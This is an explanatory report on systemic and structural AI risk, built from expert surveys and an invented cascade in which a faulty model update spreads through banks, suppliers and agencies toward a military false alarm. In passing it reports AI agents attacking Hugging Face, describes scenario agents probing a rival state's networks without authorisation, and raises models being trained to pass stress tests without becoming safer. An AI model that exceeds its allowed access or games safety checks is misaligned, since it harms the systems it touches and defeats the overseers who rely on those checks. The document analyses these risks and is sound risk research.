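Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the probability of a catastrophe from at least one of the five risks. It could range from 22%, if every catastrophe in the other four rows also counted as one of dangerous capabilities, to 95%, if no two of them ever happened together. If the risks were independent, it would be 65%, but Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The limits of this range are approximate because different groups of experts rated different rows.

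The 2020 survey avoided double counting by making respondents divide up a fixed total, but this forced them to put a catastrophe with several causes under one heading. A survey could avoid this problem by asking how much the total danger would fall without a particular cause, such as racing. Adding up the answers could still count the same disaster twice, since removing either of two necessary causes could prevent it.

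### How definitions and respondents change the answers

Estimates of AI risk can depend more on what counts as a disaster than on which experts are asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate for an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years was 5% by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly and 1% if it progressed slowly.

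Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They expected deliberate use of AI as a weapon to be the cause less often. This suggests that they take unintended failures seriously, although an event could kill 50 people without setting off a cascade.

The institute also surveyed superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the general public. The median superforecaster gave the smaller event a 70% chance, slightly more than the experts, while the public gave it 35%. In earlier forecasting research, by contrast, specialists were often much more worried than superforecasters about extreme outcomes.

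AI specialists who choose to study the dangers of AI tend to be more worried than other AI specialists. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%. All the respondents to the 2020 survey worked on AI safety or governance, and many members of the 2025 panel had nominated themselves. People who think structural risk is a confused idea are unlikely to specialise in it, so surveys of experts on it would rarely include them.

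Broader samples reduce this bias. For its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could contact from a set of leading publication venues, sent invitations that hid the topic and paid people to respond, according to its *FAQ*. But broader samples also include people who know less about the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many were unfamiliar with specific safety concepts, even though 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

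Field found that the experts divided into those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Structural risk does not fit fully into either view, because someone who thinks every AI system will remain controllable could still expect companies to race and institutions to lose skills. A survey with questions only about whether AI will escape control would not record that concern.

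AI researchers may also be the wrong experts for some of these questions. A bank regulator knows more about how a failed payment system affects other firms, and a hospital manager knows more about whether staff could work without software. Of the 2025 panel members whose type of employer is known, 69% worked at universities or other research organisations and only 5% in government.

### AI as an amplifier of other hazards

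Specialists in natural disasters and public health also see AI as a possible source of global catastrophe. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, published by the UN's disaster-risk office in 2023, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues asked experts which of 302 known hazards could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, and used 254 responses.

They ranked hazards by the share of respondents who said yes, and excluded any with fewer than five answers. All 26 people who rated international armed conflict thought it could escalate, while flash floods divided respondents almost evenly, 38 to 39. The ten hazards with the most agreement were:

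- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons, radiation, infrastructure disruption and hazards from internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict and the environmental damage it causes

This method can give odd results, because a hazard that all five of its raters consider dangerous scores higher than one that 90 out of 100 raters consider dangerous. That might partly explain why algal blooms made the list and no hazard from space did.

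AI wasn't among the 302 hazards. Respondents named it and climate change as missing, and Stauffer and colleagues described both as processes that can create or amplify other hazards. For example, AI could worsen a pandemic by helping someone design a pathogen, or a war by speeding up escalation. This supports treating AI as a risk factor. But respondents never rated AI on the same scale as the listed hazards, so the study can't show how much they agreed about it or how large they thought its effect would be.

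### Which measures experts favour

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures that AI developers could take. The experts judged each measure against four risks named in the European Union's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. For each of the eight measures that did best overall, the table gives the lowest and highest share of experts, across the four risks, who agreed that the measure would reduce the risk.

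| Measure | Agreement across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside review of how the company tests its models | 63–83% |
| Risk committees and similar internal bodies | 59–79% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |
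| Filtering of dangerous requests and outputs | 51–84% |

Incident reporting would cover near misses as well as accidents, which would help fill the gap left by studying only failures that grew large.

Limits set by a third party come closest to the common rule that Gan's race model supports, because a company couldn't relax them to keep up with a rival. But for at least one of the four risks, barely half of the experts agreed that such limits would work. Most of the other measures make each company more careful without directly changing its reasons to hurry.

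Uuk and colleagues note that the survey assumed the law would require the measures, companies would carry them out well, and competent regulators would oversee them. The experts therefore rated what the measures could achieve once governments have solved much of the structural problem. Only about 8% of the respondents worked in industry, so few could judge from experience how companies would behave under pressure.

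### Whether researchers neglect these risks

Several works say that research has concentrated on other dangers. Clarke and colleagues wrote that takeover by a single superintelligence had received far more scrutiny than the other scenarios, even though respondents thought those scenarios about as likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that discussions of existential risk should include less powerful systems as well as misaligned superhuman ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that many discussions of loss of control focus on AI systems that actively undermine control, although others emphasise "passive" loss.

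These are the impressions of people who know the field, and they aren't based on counts of papers, funding or staff. A rough substitute is the number of 2025 panel members who claimed expertise in each risk. For loss of human agency, 127 did, slightly more than for misalignment, and 109 did for multi-agent risks. Only 68 claimed expertise in competition, about half as many as in misalignment, although the panel considered the two about equally dangerous. Among these experts, competition therefore looks more neglected than the erosion of decisions. But members reported their own expertise, so someone who has read a few papers on human agency counts the same as someone who has spent a career on misalignment.

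A proper count would also need a rule for what to include. Economists have studied costly contests for decades without mentioning AI, and doctors who measure deskilling in colonoscopy may never have heard of gradual disempowerment. Counting only work that uses the vocabulary of AI safety would leave out such studies and make these risks look more neglected than they are. But if the count included every study of competition or infrastructure, it would hide how few of them connect their findings to advanced AI.

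Even a large imbalance wouldn't prove that more research would help. Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that continuing disagreement about the scenarios might mean that progress on these questions is hard. They still thought it was worth trying, because so few people had seriously done so.

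## A worked example of a cascade across institutions

Risk-pathway modelling traces how a hazard could turn into harm through steps that people can examine separately. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation use a similar method. As *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) explains, they draw event trees, which work forward from a first fault, and fault trees, which work backward from a disaster to its possible causes.

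*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six AI risks, each from a hazard, through an event that releases it, to a consequence. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model that can hack, the event is an attack, and the consequence might be damage to critical infrastructure. Developers could act early on this path by limiting what the model can do, and a power company could act later by strengthening its defences. Chin avoids the more familiar term "threat modelling" because it implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none.

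The maps are qualitative, and each covers one scenario among many. They also fit structural risks less neatly. In Chin's map of a war that grows out of an AI race, the hazard is an unstable political situation, and almost anything could be the event. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) suggests why such cases are difficult. It is fairly easy to study how a system acts on its immediate surroundings, but much harder to assess what happens inside the system and how the effects spread through society.

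### The setting

This example is an illustration, not a forecast. In an imaginary country, a few AI models run most trading, lending, software maintenance and public administration. The most popular is Model A.

Competition has already removed much of the country's slack. Model A's developer used to test each update on 1% of customers for a week, but cut the trial to an hour because its rivals released updates faster. Banks hold less spare cash than they used to. Medical distributors have reduced their stocks from ten days to three, and the benefits agency has let most of its manual staff go. Each cut saved money in every year without a crisis, but together they are a form of value erosion because they reduced the country's ability to cope when something breaks.

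| Link | What happens | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A faulty update makes many agents misjudge the same banks | Recorded for updates that crash computers; argued for errors of judgement |
| 2 | The agents withdraw money together | Recorded with people, simulated with AI |
| 3 | Payments stall | Recorded for short periods |
| 4 | Suppliers stop delivering | Recorded in single industries; argued for a whole economy |
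| 5 | Agencies that use Model A misread the crisis | Argued, with indirect support from tests |
| 6 | Too few staff can do the work by hand | Partly recorded; experiments on lost skills disagree |
| 7 | A rival state takes the disruption for an attack | False alarms recorded; the rest argued |

### From a bad update to a bank run

The update makes Model A read banks' accounts as if credit promised to customers were money already lost, so several sound banks look close to failure.

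The CrowdStrike outage showed that one faulty file can reach millions of machines at once. Crashed computers are easy to notice, but agents with this fault would keep working and give plausible reasons for their decisions. Nobody has recorded an error of judgement spreading through a whole industry in this way.

A longer trial would probably break the link. If only 1% of customers had the update, their withdrawals would be too small to hurt a bank, and the developer could compare their agents' decisions with everyone else's. But security fixes also arrive as updates, and a week's trial of a fix would leave 99% of customers exposed to a weakness that attackers may already know about.

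In the example, everyone gets the update within an hour. One of the affected banks owes its depositors 100 and has assets worth 104, including 15 in cash. Agents running Model A control 40 of the deposits and withdraw all 40 in a day. Once its cash is gone, the bank has to raise another 25 quickly, and buyers will pay only 80% of what its other assets are worth. It has to sell assets worth 31.25, and the loss of 6.25 exceeds its 4 in equity, leaving it insolvent.

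The agents' judgement was false in the morning but had become true by the evening, so rolling back the update the next day wouldn't end the crisis. A corrected model would also advise depositors to leave. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that stopping a component may not stop the process it has started.

People have caused many bank runs, and AI depositors caused them in the FRAIL simulations. In this case, the best protection is for depositors to use different models. If half of those accounts had used a model without the fault, withdrawals of 20 would have cost the bank only 1.25, and it would have survived, assuming the unaffected agents didn't react by withdrawing too. A second model also costs money, gives attackers another target and may be less accurate. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models often choose the same wrong answers, so a second supplier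 may protect a bank less than it expects.

A trading halt could stop the prices of the banks' shares and bonds from collapsing while people look for the cause. In 2010 a five-second pause in trading was enough for buyers to return. In this example, staff might need days to establish that the banks had been sound, and freezing withdrawals for that long would keep companies from paying wages. People who expect a freeze also have a reason to withdraw their money before it starts. In March 2020, investors left American money-market funds faster as the funds approached the point at which a rule let them suspend withdrawals. Regulators later abolished the rule.

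Stress tests could reveal the danger in advance. Regulators already ask banks how they would cope with a recession, and they could also feed the same false report to every institution's agents and add up the resulting sales. Testing each institution separately could miss the problem. If a market can absorb sales of 12 in a day and five funds would each sell 4, every fund passes its own test, but together they would sell 20. Regulators would have to repeat the test after each major update, and developers might train their models to pass it without making them safer.

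### From stalled payments to missing supplies

Banks and companies often pay their bills with money they expect to receive the same day. Suppose company A owes B 10, B owes C 10, C owes A 10, and each has only 2. Nobody can pay, even though the debts cancel out. If someone lends 8 to A, all 30 of debt can be settled, because A can pay B, B can pay C, C can pay A, and A can then repay the loan.

Central banks exist partly to make such loans. In 1985 a software fault at the Bank of New York left it paying for government bonds that it couldn't pass on to buyers. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight, and the problem didn't spread. A central bank can create as much of its own currency as it needs, so the cascade would most likely stop here. Payments would stay blocked for days only if the central bank hesitated. In this example it does, because central banks are supposed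 to lend to solvent banks that are short of cash, and its analysts use Model A, which rates these banks as insolvent.

Suppliers then face customers who can't pay. Businesses can manage without banks for months if they trust each other. When a dispute closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970, people went on paying with cheques that nobody could cash. Shopkeepers and publicans knew their customers well enough to judge whose cheques were good. In the imaginary country, AI agents set the terms on which suppliers give credit, and they have just downgraded every customer of the suspect banks. Because of decision erosion, few sales managers have dealt with those customers themselves, so they have little basis for overruling the agents and giving credit on trust, as the Irish shopkeepers did.

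How soon this harms anyone depends on how much stock distributors hold. If deliveries stop for a week, a distributor with ten days' supplies can keep a hospital going, but one with three days' supplies leaves it short for four days. Shortages of this kind have closed factories in other countries, as when the 2011 earthquake in Japan interrupted car production abroad. The claim that unpaid bills could interrupt production across most of an economy is an extrapolation.

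Larger stocks would break the link, but medicines expire and warehouses cost money. A distributor that voluntarily kept ten days of supplies would have to charge more than one that kept three. Hospitals or regulators could remove this disadvantage by requiring every distributor to hold the same reserve, but patients or taxpayers would then pay for it.

### Agencies that share the fault

The central bank's mistake is easy to make because it looks like caution. Suppose officials initially think there is a 10% chance that the banks are insolvent, and that a model judges such cases correctly 90% of the time. A warning from one model should raise their estimate to 50%, and a second warning from an independent model should raise it to 90%. But if the second warning comes from the same model, the estimate should stay at 50%. Officials who treat the depositors' agents and their own analysts as separate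 sources, when both rely on the same model, will put the chance of insolvency at 90% instead of 50%.

This link rests mainly on argument. Kim and colleagues' results on AI judges suggest that similar systems are poor at catching each other's errors, but no agency is known to have misread a crisis for this reason. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that the number of safeguards generally matters less than what they depend on, so three agencies that all consult Model A amount to one check.

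The simplest way to break the link is to keep bank examiners who can read accounts themselves. They would find the promised credit in the wrong column within hours, if someone asked them to look and was willing to believe them over the model.

If an incident-reporting law required Model A's developer to tell regulators about any update that sharply changed its customers' decisions, they would learn on the first day that the banks' ratings had fallen because of the update, not because of the banks. However, the developer might not have noticed the change, or might delay reporting it for fear of lawsuits. Publishing the report could also frighten depositors who had not yet withdrawn any money. Regulators could keep it confidential at first, but other customers would then act on bad ratings for longer.

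### Too few people to do the work

The benefits agency normally processes 60,000 claims a day. Its agents no longer send money through the suspect banks, so managers switch them off. The agency has 200 people who can still process claims by hand, and together they handle 12,000 a day, or 60 each. After five days, 240,000 claims are waiting. Even if the repaired system can process 72,000 a day, clearing the backlog takes another 20 days, because 60,000 new claims still arrive each day.

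The delay is much less harmful if staff can tell which claims are urgent. If a fifth of the claims come from people who couldn't otherwise afford food or rent, 200 trained people are just enough to process those claims. If only 50 are left, 9,000 urgent claims go unpaid every day. An agency therefore needs only enough trained people to handle its urgent work without the AI.

The CrowdStrike outage supports part of this, since some services coped by using paper and others took days to clear their backlogs. The agency would be in trouble whatever the experiments on deskilling eventually show, because the people who had the skill have left.

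Regular drills would keep the remaining staff in practice and show managers how many people they need. A department that worked by hand on four of its 250 working days a year, at a fifth of its normal speed, would lose about 1.3% of its annual output. That seems a small loss, although people whose claims arrive on those days would have to wait. A drill on a quiet day also can't reproduce a week in which the phones are unreliable and the staff can't reach their own savings.

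Moon and Boudreaux's proposal for a minimum human presence in high-stakes decisions could help at two points. A person would have to approve very large withdrawals, and essential services would have to keep enough trained staff. The second requirement would probably help more. A bank official with ten seconds for each approval might approve the withdrawals without checking them, whereas trained staff are useful even if nobody spots the model's mistake. But they cost money every year, so the rule would have to apply equally to competitors.

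### A rival state and the incident channel

The disruption then spreads to a rival state, whose exporters stop receiving payments. Maintenance agents running Model A search for the cause and probe the rival's banking networks thousands of times an hour. The rival's government sees foreign software testing its defences while its trade collapses, and it knows that the first country's government uses the same software. It cuts data links and puts its forces on alert. These steps delay the repair and look hostile to the first country, which thinks it has a banking crisis.

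Governments have misread harmless events before. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews. It can also take time to find out who is behind an AI incident. OpenAI needed more than a week to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The claim that a false alarm could lead to fighting rests only on argument, and states have so far not gone to war after false alarms of this kind.

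A rival might also do nothing. In one ending of the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for testing policies, the leading blocs often ignore cyberattacks on their rivals. That would avoid a war but leave each side to repair the damage alone.

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from the two governments that match, except that the American version uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese version uses "AI". According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify a call, or what each side would disclose. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)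 reports that on 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

Analysts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described some of what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for using it would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

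Model A's probing might meet Triolo's test, but a government can't explain an incident it doesn't understand. If the developer hasn't reported the faulty update, officials can say only that they aren't attacking. This may still be worth saying before the rival raises its alert level. The 1995 case suggests that each side also needs to get the message to the people watching the screens.

A caller could also lie, since a state that had launched a real attack would have good reason to call it an accident. Technical records would make a claim of accident more believable, but sharing them could expose weaknesses in the caller's systems. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how the two sides protect such information.

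The politics are difficult too. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Chinese officials at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, says they naturally see proposals to limit a capability as a trap. Later that year, the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two presidents were friendly when they met on 19 November 2026, but that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see new American restrictions on AI chips as a test of the truce.

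The channel is cheap, and it addresses the step in the cascade where an economic crisis could become a war. It wouldn't reopen banks or deliver medicine.

### How likely the whole chain is

If each of the seven links in the chain has a 50% chance of holding once the previous one has, the chance that all seven hold is about 0.8%. This is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about the future.

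But the calculation assumes that the links are independent. Suppose instead that half of all countries have kept their slack, and each link has a 10% chance of occurring in them, while the other half have lost it, and each link has a 90% chance. The average for a single link is still 50%, but the chance of the whole chain occurring in a randomly chosen country is about 24%, nearly all of it from the countries without slack. These figures are invented, but they show why value erosion matters more than its effect on any one link suggests, since it can weaken the banks, the distributors and the agencies at the same time.

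Breaking one link prevents only this particular cascade. Even if every bank stayed open, a cyberattack on ports might stop suppliers from delivering. Measures that help in many scenarios, such as trained staff and spare stocks, are therefore a better investment than measures designed for one, as long as they don't all rely on the same software or power supply.

### What would make the damage permanent

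Even if all seven links held, the imaginary country would still have its people, farms, factories and knowledge. Some people might die in hospitals without supplies, and the recession could last for years. Banks could reopen once the government guaranteed their deposits and someone corrected the accounts. An existential catastrophe would require much more, but the cascade could contribute to such a catastrophe in three ways.

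The false alarm could start a nuclear war if leaders acted on it and the other side retaliated. To become an existential catastrophe, the war would have to spread far beyond the two countries and either kill everyone or leave the survivors permanently unable to rebuild. The agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command only partly guards against leaders acting on a false alarm, because people can misread a crisis without AI.

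The government might also give AI systems emergency control over payments, food distribution and the police, because it has too few people to run them. This would become an existential catastrophe only if people lost every realistic way to reverse it and the same happened across most of the world. One country that had kept its human institutions could show others how to rebuild theirs.

The third possibility is that another disaster, such as a pandemic, arrives before the country has recovered. The cascade would then be a risk factor, and the pandemic would still have to be severe enough to do permanent damage worldwide.

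Slow recovery wouldn't prove that any of these had happened. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, failure to recover by a given date doesn't show that recovery is impossible.

The same paper warns against judging countermeasures by the share of crises that do permanent damage. In a hypothetical set of 100 crises, two do permanent damage. Better safeguards then prevent 80 of the recoverable crises and one of the permanent ones. One of the remaining 19 does permanent damage, so the share rises from 2% to about 5%, even though the safeguards have halved the number of existential catastrophes.
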